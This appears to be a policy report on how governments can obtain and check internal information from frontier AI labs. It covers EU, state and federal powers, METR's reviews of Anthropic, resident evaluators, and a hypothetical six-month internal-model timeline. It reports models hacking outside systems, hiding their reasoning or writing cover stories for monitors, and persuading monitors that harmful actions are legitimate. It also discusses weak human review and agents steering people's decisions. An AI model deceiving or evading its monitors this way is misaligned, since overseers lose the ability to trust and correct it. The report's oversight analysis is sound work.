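Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation a developer has to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a lab that has otherwise obeyed the Act can still be fined for a careless reply.

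If the documents are not enough, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and appoint outside experts to help. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Such a test could reveal that a company had understated a model's hacking ability. It would be little help in checking a claim that staff review the model's work, because that evidence is in the company's logs, which officials would have to request under Article 91.

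The Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no express right to enter a lab's offices. In an antitrust case, by contrast, its officials can arrive unannounced, copy files and question staff on the spot.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. No fine is publicly known so far.

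### What the states can do

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general would therefore need evidence of what the company knew, such as a message in which an engineer disputes the published result. A general California law allows the attorney general to subpoena records during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit. Finding a reason to investigate is harder, because the Office of Emergency Services, which reads the confidential summaries of internal use, may doubt that it can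 share them with the attorney general.

New York's DIGIT belongs to the department that examines the state's banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT much weaker powers than a bank examiner has. A rule requiring companies to attach the evidence behind their summaries would probably be the simplest way for DIGIT to get it. The state's attorney general can sue over violations and use an older law against repeated or persistent fraud to subpoena records.

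Illinois's annual audit is the only one of these state checks that will happen even if no one suspects a problem. An auditor given only the framework and the finished reports can confirm that they match each other, but an auditor who can also read monitoring logs and interview engineers can find out whether the company did what the reports describe. The companies will presumably hire and pay the auditors, so an official who receives an audit should ask what the auditor requested and did not get.

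### The accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company itself rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that the company had not put them in place. In September, the group also accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments.

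OpenAI said at the time that it was confident it had complied with the law, Fortune reported. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and said its tests suggested this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

Neither accusation is publicly known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the July hack. The attorney general's office does not usually confirm or deny investigations, so its silence doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong.

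OpenAI's defense in February may have been correct. But because SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, the company benefits from unclear wording in it. An official can reduce this problem by asking about ambiguous wording when a framework comes out, before the company has a launch to defend. The question in February was relatively easy to settle because the framework and the model's risk rating were public. But an investigator would have needed the underlying tests to check OpenAI's claim that the model could not work autonomously for long.

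### Federal powers

The FTC has the most practical means of getting a lab's internal information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions under oath, even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and their big investors about their partnerships, and in September 2025 it questioned several companies about companion chatbots. When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. OpenAI reportedly received one in 2023.

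The FTC can act on a false claim only if the claim could mislead consumers about something that matters to them. A system card that overstated a product's safeguards might qualify. The FTC would find it much harder to act on a false summary sent to California in confidence, since no consumer would have read it.

Under securities law, the SEC can similarly subpoena emails and take sworn testimony if it suspects that a company misled investors, whether the company is listed or sold its shares privately. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so its chief executive and finance chief must now personally certify its regular financial reports. A false statement about safety would still have to be material to investors to count as securities fraud.

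A congressional committee can ask questions more freely, because it needs only a legislative purpose. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas, and most inquiries start with a letter that the company can answer as it likes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about one such exchange. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's statement was an interpretation of the facts, which a law against false statements is poorly suited to correct. A committee that had asked for transcripts of the incidents could have formed its own view.

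If it is still in force, section 705 of the Defense Production Act could give the government more access to a lab than any of these, because it allows inspection of premises and property as well as records. The Biden administration used it only to collect reports. To use it again, a president would first have to define the purpose of the inquiry and establish that no other agency already had adequate data.

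Labs also give federal officials a lot of information voluntarily, and lying about it can still be a crime. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the federal government risks up to five years in prison, even if they had no duty to say anything. This covers an answer to CAISSI's testers or an incident report to the Super Intelligence Force. It does not cover honest mistakes, and a company that declines to mention something usually hasn't broken this law.

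### What METR found at Anthropic

None of these powers has yet led to a public account of whether a lab's safety report was right. The best evidence of what a check can find comes from METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's reports with the company's agreement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 15. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers its models very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. It also expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would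 probably stop most of any remaining harm.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, presents METR's assessment of that argument. The reviewers based it only on the internal version of the report and call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

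Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. For a government, this is much less reassuring than the conclusion that the risk is low, because the next model may be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

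*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes METR's specific criticisms. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. METR thought the benchmark was a poor proxy for this because it left out some ways of fooling a monitor, such as persuading it that a harmful action is legitimate, which models later did in real incidents. One incident also seemed to fit the kind of hidden, situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, so the reviewers doubted that whole line of argument.

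Anthropic left some material out of the public version of its report, including examples of worrying behavior by earlier models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading these examples, METR's reviewers considered two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public report suggested. An outsider who believed every sentence of the public report could still have formed too favorable an impression. METR urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items. It also recommended testing the whole monitoring system by attacking it, and considering how AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

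In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", an error that an official who had read only the survey's summary could not have noticed. METR also thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence, but it accepted that the risk was very low because of its own later tests and other evidence.

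Preparing records for outside reviewers can also lead a company to check its own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's July search found three break-ins by its models but missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass. The company found nothing else as severe, but it did not discover the false homicide tip and the visa applications until later in September.

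METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR announced that a trial attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Deeper access has come with more secrecy. On November 5, METR published a second study of Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, for which it had seen extensive private data. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of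 the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. An official would want to pursue this disagreement, but most of the evidence needed to settle it is private. The Commission could ask Anthropic for the unredacted Risk Report under Article 91. A federal agency or a state attorney general would need a subpoena or the company's consent.

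### Evaluators who work inside the lab

On October 15 Anthropic began giving six METR employees roughly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. 春夏冬 describes the terms. The six have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't block their publications. It can demand cuts in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them, but METR may state publicly how much access it had.

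Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. US nuclear plants are perhaps a closer match. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and its rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can stay at one site for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

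METR's six may do similar daily work, but their legal position is different. A bank or a power company cannot choose its inspectors or send them home, while METR is at Anthropic under a contract. Resident examiners can also fail. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase while one of its offices built up a position that lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted key information about the position from its regular reports.

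Amodei has come to favor making such access compulsory. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed mandatory third-party testing. In September he promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic and called on every frontier company to do the same. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would put evaluators inside frontier labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training runs. Under such a law, a lab could not end the arrangement after a bad review. Its drafters would still have to decide who appoints the evaluators and whether the evaluators report to the public, the government or both.

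### Objections to resident evaluators

Reviewers who share an office with a company's staff may come to see things as the company does, a problem known as capture. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it isn't independent, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence. But in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it found the evidence or methods lacking and still accepted the conclusion that risk was low. METR may well have been right each time, but outsiders who can't see the evidence have to trust its judgment.

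A government could limit capture by choosing the evaluators, rotating them as the nuclear regulator does, and charging the labs a fee that goes to the evaluators whatever they find. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. METR is discussing paying for part of its own work.

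Labs fear that an evaluator who also works with their rivals will accidentally reveal trade secrets. Anthropic withholds model architecture for this reason, saying it is rarely relevant to risk, and keeps METR's six evaluators separate from the rest of METR. The fear is reasonable, but it is a much better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. An official with a duty of confidentiality could work the same way.

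Every extra person with access to a lab's systems is someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Six people add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, provided they work on company machines and cannot copy the weights. A government office that collected unredacted reports from every lab would be a more tempting target. It is probably safer for officials to read the most sensitive material at the lab and take away only their notes.

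CAISI has too few experts to check the labs' reports by hand. Placing six evaluators at each of the five American labs that have testing agreements with it would take 30 people, and its whole budget would pay for at most 40. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 12 years of working days to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. Evaluators will therefore have to rely on AI, often the lab's own, for most of the reading. They can test it by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. They should also choose for themselves which transcripts to search, since Anthropic's first search failed because it left some out.

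A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but an auditor of an AI lab has no agreed standard to use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra values outside evaluators but worries that people are talking about audits before there is much to audit against. On this view, labs should publish their evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

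This is a strong objection to relying on an evaluator's overall verdict that risk is "low". It is weaker for factual claims, such as when staff began using a model, how many alerts a person reviewed, or whether a survey answer was missing. An evaluator inside the lab can check those claims today, and officials should ask for those checks first.

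## Training runs and internal use that no one has to report

The table below shows how governments could learn about seven kinds of activity inside an American frontier lab in December 2026. "Required" means the lab must by law report at least part of the activity. "Voluntary" means officials find out only if the lab tells them or publishes the information. "Inferable" means officials can estimate the activity from outside signs such as power use. "Unseen" means they have no regular way to learn about it.

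| Activity | US federal | US states | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planned training run | Unseen | Unseen | Required | Unseen |
| A run under way | Inferable | Inferable | Required | Inferable |
| An unfinished model's abilities | Voluntary | Unseen | Unseen | Voluntary |
| Internal use by AI agents | Voluntary | Required | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| The share of research done by AI | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
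| How the lab divides its compute | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Who can change a model's instructions or values | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

### What the unseen cells contain

Thirteen of the 28 cells are unseen, and only three are required, which give officials little information. A lab's notice to the EU only has to show that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The states' internal-use summaries cover catastrophic risk, so a lab can leave out its agents' routine activity. A lab that never intends to sell a model in Europe can also argue that it owes the EU no notice. If it is right, the EU can see no more of that model's training than the UK can, and only the risk summaries are still required.

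The US and British governments do not see planned training runs, because satellite images and power records can show a lab's capacity but not its plans.

How a lab divides its computing matters because it affects how fast AI could speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses this at length. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

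The argument relies on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If AI does all of a lab's research, each improvement in the AI acts like adding researchers, but further improvements also get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. An earlier analysis of three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

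That estimate rests on limited data and simple models. Chan and colleagues say a better one would require data on how companies split their research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI that does research. No government regularly receives those figures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the outside evaluator METR had planned to verify a related figure, how much computing Anthropic gave to safety, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment.

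The item in the last row of the table is almost as poorly documented. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, which give an official a good idea of what a public model is supposed to value. But an official can't learn from them which employees can give an internal copy different instructions, who can retrain it with different values, or whether anyone has to approve the change. A company could answer these questions with a list of permissions and a log of changes, both of which it should already have.

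### How far ahead the internal models are

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

A lead of a few months now makes a large difference in capability. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks models can complete, double roughly every four months. METR estimates that the average lead in early 2026 was two months, and at that rate a model with such a lead could handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the best public model can. GPT-4 was six months ahead before its release, and a model with that lead now could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

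Some results from unreleased models are public. Madison Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 2026) that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. The public knows about these models because the companies wanted to announce the proofs. A lab whose model found a cheaper way to train its successor would have much less reason to announce it.

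Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

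The sources are anonymous, and the account gives no test scores or dates that an official could check. Employees who think their company is careless also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are satisfied. But the mathematical results support the claim of a large gap, and the companies do not dispute it in the article. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its own use of models.

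If labs stopped releasing their strongest models, perhaps for good safety reasons, governments would learn less about those models. The states' transparency reports, the EU's model report and the federal 30-day review all depend on a planned or actual release, so they would cover only the weaker models that labs still sold. To keep track of the strongest models, governments could ask labs to report any decision to hold back a finished model and explain why.

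### How much of the research AI does

The labs have published several figures for how much of their own work AI now does:

| Company | What it measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 90%, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Workdays of agent effort per human workday in its research organization | 5.7, November 2026 |
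| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88%, October 2026 |

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research that Claude leads rose even faster, from about 1% in February or March 2026. Anthropic grades this work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The company says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

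Google DeepMind's figures, reported by the news site Decrypt, sound much more modest than Anthropic's. AI wrote most of its production code, but the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. The two companies may differ less than their figures do, because a task Claude leads under human supervision would count toward Anthropic's 26%, while a similar task at Google might count toward the 88% that still needed a person. Officials can't rank the labs from figures like these and can learn more by tracking one company's figure over time.

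The figures also give little indication of whether people can still check the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If an accident produced 5,000 serious flags, reviewers would need about two years to read them at that pace, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

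Companies have a strong incentive to remove the remaining human steps. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. As AI speeds up the other work, these waits take up a larger share of the total time, so removing each human step saves proportionally more time. People still set the main research directions and make the most consequential decisions, but in one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues say that frontier companies expect AI to become able to develop its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

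### Apollo's warning and the gaps in the rules

Apollo Research's April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and found almost no rules or policies for this internal use. It warned that a model with hidden aims of its own could help build its successors and pass those aims on to them, or that a company could use AI to speed up its research and gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

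Apollo compared AI with other dangerous research, which often requires permission or safeguards before there is a product to sell. It recommended that AI labs extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide which people and AI systems may use a new model and for what, and set up internal bodies to oversee this. It also recommended that labs share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies.

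The 2026 incidents support part of the warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of an unreleased model, and they caused harm outside the company before any customer could use the model. None of the published incidents shows a model successfully corrupting its successor, but this second danger would be hard for outsiders to confirm even if it had begun.

Kwon and Casper later found three gaps in American and European rules. Some rules don't make clear whether they cover internal models, as the dispute over the EU AI Act shows. Companies also assess compliance at fixed points even though their internal models keep changing, and regulators depend on the companies for the information needed to notice a problem.

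Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify what a company has to measure. The second problem would be easier to fix. California already receives summaries of internal risk, and requiring a short list of figures would make them much more useful. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) that safeguards must address risky internal uses as well as public releases.

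### Why internal use matters most for power

A few people can direct a strong internal model before anyone outside the company has tested it. While only the lab has the model, the public lacks the protection that release provides, because outsiders can't look for hidden behavior in it or use it themselves, for instance to find weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker does.

Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government depend on nobody being able to vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. They estimate that, once AI can match expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, one lab's computing could support at least the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Whoever directed such a workforce would depend far less on people who might refuse to cooperate.

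Two things make this outcome less likely. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does in general, which would give other institutions time to adapt. Competitors could also catch up. If they are only a few months behind, anyone who wanted to exploit a secret lead would have to act quickly. But a lab that was using AI to speed up its research might stay ahead, and outsiders who did not know about the lead would have no reason to hurry.

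Many proposals to monitor internal use aim to catch AI that escapes human control, and they could miss people who abuse their control of it. If three executives approved every important decision, their lab would score well on a measure of human involvement. An official worried about such abuse should also ask how many people must agree before the lab starts a large training run, removes a model's safeguards or changes its values, and whether one of them can fire the others.

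### Proposals to report automated research

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a framework in October 2026 that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, the Super Intelligence Force was shaping the government's relationship with the labs.

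An August blueprint from ARI (2026) is more specific about timing. Developers would report confidentially to the federal government every quarter, using measures that an auditor could check, and would describe how people oversee the automated work. They would have to report a material change within four business days, the same deadline listed companies have for reporting a material cybersecurity incident. ARI singles out automated research as the capability most likely to make safety standards out of date before anyone can revise them. Quarterly reports alone would be too slow for that, so the four-day rule may matter more.

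Chan and colleagues want companies to give governments and outside auditors three kinds of information. The first is evidence on what could slow an intelligence explosion, including how long training runs take and how much computing power experiments need. The second is early signs that such an explosion has begun, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI. The third covers oversight: who decides to expand internal use, how AI influences high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong. They also suggest that independent testers could evaluate a model before the lab uses it internally, which would give a government access much earlier than any current American arrangement.

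These duties would apply mainly to companies whose AI research ability is at the frontier or above some threshold. Such a threshold fits the risk better than one based on training compute, but a government would need information from a lab to know whether the lab had crossed it.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that CAISI, the US testing center, quickly write a standard for these reports. Their most practical idea is a test of human review. A lab would hide known flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, in its agents' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds. Labs have tested their AI monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Apollo has run such tests for Anthropic and OpenAI and might gain work from the standard,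 but that isn't a reason to reject the idea.

Labs would measure how long after an agent's action a person corrects it, since a sudden increase could mean that reviewers were overwhelmed. They would report how autonomous their AI was in each kind of research task and how much computing power agents could use for experiments without asking. They would also flag any line of research in which AI led every task, because a company-wide average could hide it.

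The last group of measures concerns decisions. A lab would list the decisions it reserves for people and report any that an agent made anyway. It would also plant bad proposals and count how many the responsible people rejected, because formal approval can mean little. In one experiment, people advised by AI agents with secret instructions to favor a particular option chose that option 86% of the time.

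Other groups want similar information through legislation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress require labs to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, and that it protect whistleblowers. The think tank also recommends giving the testing center at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget, so that someone could read and question the reports.

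California may act sooner. In November a state agency recommended requiring labs to report how automated their research is, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that under the plan, independent testers would also examine models both during training and before release, and the state could cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

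### The case against

One objection to required reporting is the burden on companies. They would have to classify a great deal of work, in categories that would keep changing as their agents took on new tasks. Separate forms for California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels would multiply the effort. But only a few very large companies would have to report, and Anthropic and OpenAI already collect much of the information. One shared standard would resolve most of the objection. The burden on the government could be the bigger problem, because its small testing center would have to question the companies' answers.

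Information that labs report to governments could leak. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would find it very useful to know how a lab divides its computing and which research tasks its agents do well, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this kind of reason. A leak could also intensify the race by convincing rivals that they were falling behind. These risks are a good reason not to collect the technical details of experiments, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of people who must approve a training run.

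Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research are noisy. The share of code that AI writes can't rise much above 90%, so it will soon stop showing change. Agents may also write more code than a task needs, which raises the share without speeding up the research. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, yet in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. If a high figure triggered new duties, a lab could stay below the limit by grading tasks as "AI collaborates" instead of "AI leads".

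CSET objects that new data may not settle whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau, because experts who disagree about this have different assumptions about how AI research works. It still thinks better access to such data would be valuable. No single number seems able to show whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but officials can learn a lot from factual answers, such as which decisions an agent made or how many planted flaws the reviewers missed, without having to predict the pace of progress.

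Reports on internal models could help a government abuse its power over the labs. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls on research could let a government slow every company except one it favors. The Trump administration has already taken one lab's models offline and reportedly chosen who could use others. An official who learned that a lab had a uniquely strong secret model might also want to use it instead of checking it.

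Confidential reporting could make this worse if every report went to the same office, so more than one independent body should receive the basic facts, for example a federal agency and congressional committee members from both parties. The law should also protect anyone who takes evidence of abuse to a court or an inspector general.

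## A worked case: one model kept inside a lab for six months

The lab in this case is invented. It is a large American company that sells models in Europe and has offices in California and New York. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has testing agreements with CAISSI and the UK's AISI. On December 14, 2026, it sets aside 200,000 chips like those at Colossus 2 for a new model and estimates how much computing the training will take. Training starts on January 4, 2027, and ends on March 26. From March 29, the lab's researchers use the model to write code and run experiments. On September 28 the lab releases it worldwide.

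Nothing goes wrong during the six months, so the lab doesn't have to file incident reports. It follows the law as its lawyers interpret it, and sends summaries of internal risk to its state government on the last day of each quarter. Six months is about how long OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it.

### Month by month

In the table, "certain" means a law plainly requires the item by that date. "Likely" means a law probably requires it, or outside evidence would usually show it. "Goodwill" means the lab can decline to provide it.

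| Date | Who learns | What they learn | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 28, 2026 | EU AI Office | A model above 10^25 operations is coming, and its estimated compute | Likely |
| By January 1, 2027 | New York | The lab's name, owners and contacts, but nothing about the model | Certain |
| January to March | Power analyst | The site could train a frontier model, but not that it is doing so | Likely |
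| March 31 | California, New York | A summary of internal risk | Certain, but it may omit the new model |
| June 30 | California, New York | The next summary, with a conclusion about the new model | Summary certain, mention of the model likely |
| From August 29 | CAISSI, NSA | What the model can do in their own tests | Goodwill |
| About September 21 | UK AISI | The same | Goodwill |
| September 28 | Everyone | The public transparency report | Certain |
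| September 28 to October 19 | EU AI Office | The full model report, with test results and past uses | Certain for a lab that keeps to the Code |

**December and January.** The EU notice is the only information about the model that any government gets before training starts. It must state the estimated compute and how it was estimated, according to PPC Land. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", which supports the December date.

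The notice is likely rather than certain because Apollo Research reads the Act's research exemption as covering everything before deployment, including planning, pre-training and post-training. On that reading, the lab could wait at least until its staff began using the model. But the Commission enforces the Act, and a lab that wants to sell the model in Europe would gain little from disputing the point. The run would take about seven hours to pass 10^25 operations, and if the lab waited until then, the notice would be due by January 18.

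An analyst watching the site would see about 430 megawatts of computing equipment, enough to perform more than 10^26 operations in three days. The analyst would have seen the same in November. Power readings taken at very short intervals might show the rhythm of a large run starting in January and stopping in late March, but few people outside the company are likely to have them.

**March to June.** California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the lab's safety framework to describe how the lab reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a frontier model "extensively internally". If the lab follows its framework, it should have an assessment by March 29, when its researchers start work. The summary due on March 31 could include that assessment, but the lab may have already finished writing it, so it is safer to expect the assessment in the summary due on June 30.

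Even in June, the states may learn only that the lab considers the risk low, and not what the model can do.

In the spring, the AI Office could ask the lab for more information, and it would know from the December notice which model to ask about. According to the Office's FAQ, a developer's technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use, and national authorities can have the Office request information for them. The lab might answer that it owes no documentation for a model it has not yet put on the market, and the Office has few staff to pursue the point.

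The new model could also appear in the lab's half-yearly update on its best public model if the lab is using it to develop the public model further, although a "high-level" description might not name it.

**July to September.** By July the lab may be planning its next training run with the new model's help. It would then have to notify the AI Office again, and the office could know about two unreleased models without having seen a test result for either.

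The federal government's 30 days would presumably be the 30 days before the public release, since this lab doesn't release the model to trusted partners first. The lab could have asked months earlier whether its model was a "covered frontier model", but an answer from April might not hold in August. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the agencies must maintain their classified benchmarks, presumably to keep up with new models.

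The federal testers may also keep what they learn to themselves. Early access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so California and the AI Office might hear nothing until the release. AISI's date is based on the assumptions that it gets the model about a week before release, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the White House does not ask the lab to delay Britain's access.

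A government therefore probably first learns that the model exists on December 28, 2026. The first tests could begin on August 29, 2027, and within days officials could know what the model can do, but both depend on goodwill. The law guarantees no account of the model's abilities until September 28, nine months after the notice and six months after the lab's researchers started using the model. No law guarantees a government test, though any government can try the public version from September 28.

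### If the lab never plans to release it

Suppose the lab decides in December to keep the model permanently for its own research. It would have a good argument that it owes the EU no notice, because the Commission's FAQ also describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market".

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. By this account, the lab must give notice if some of its researchers work in, for example, Dublin, even if no customer ever uses the model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

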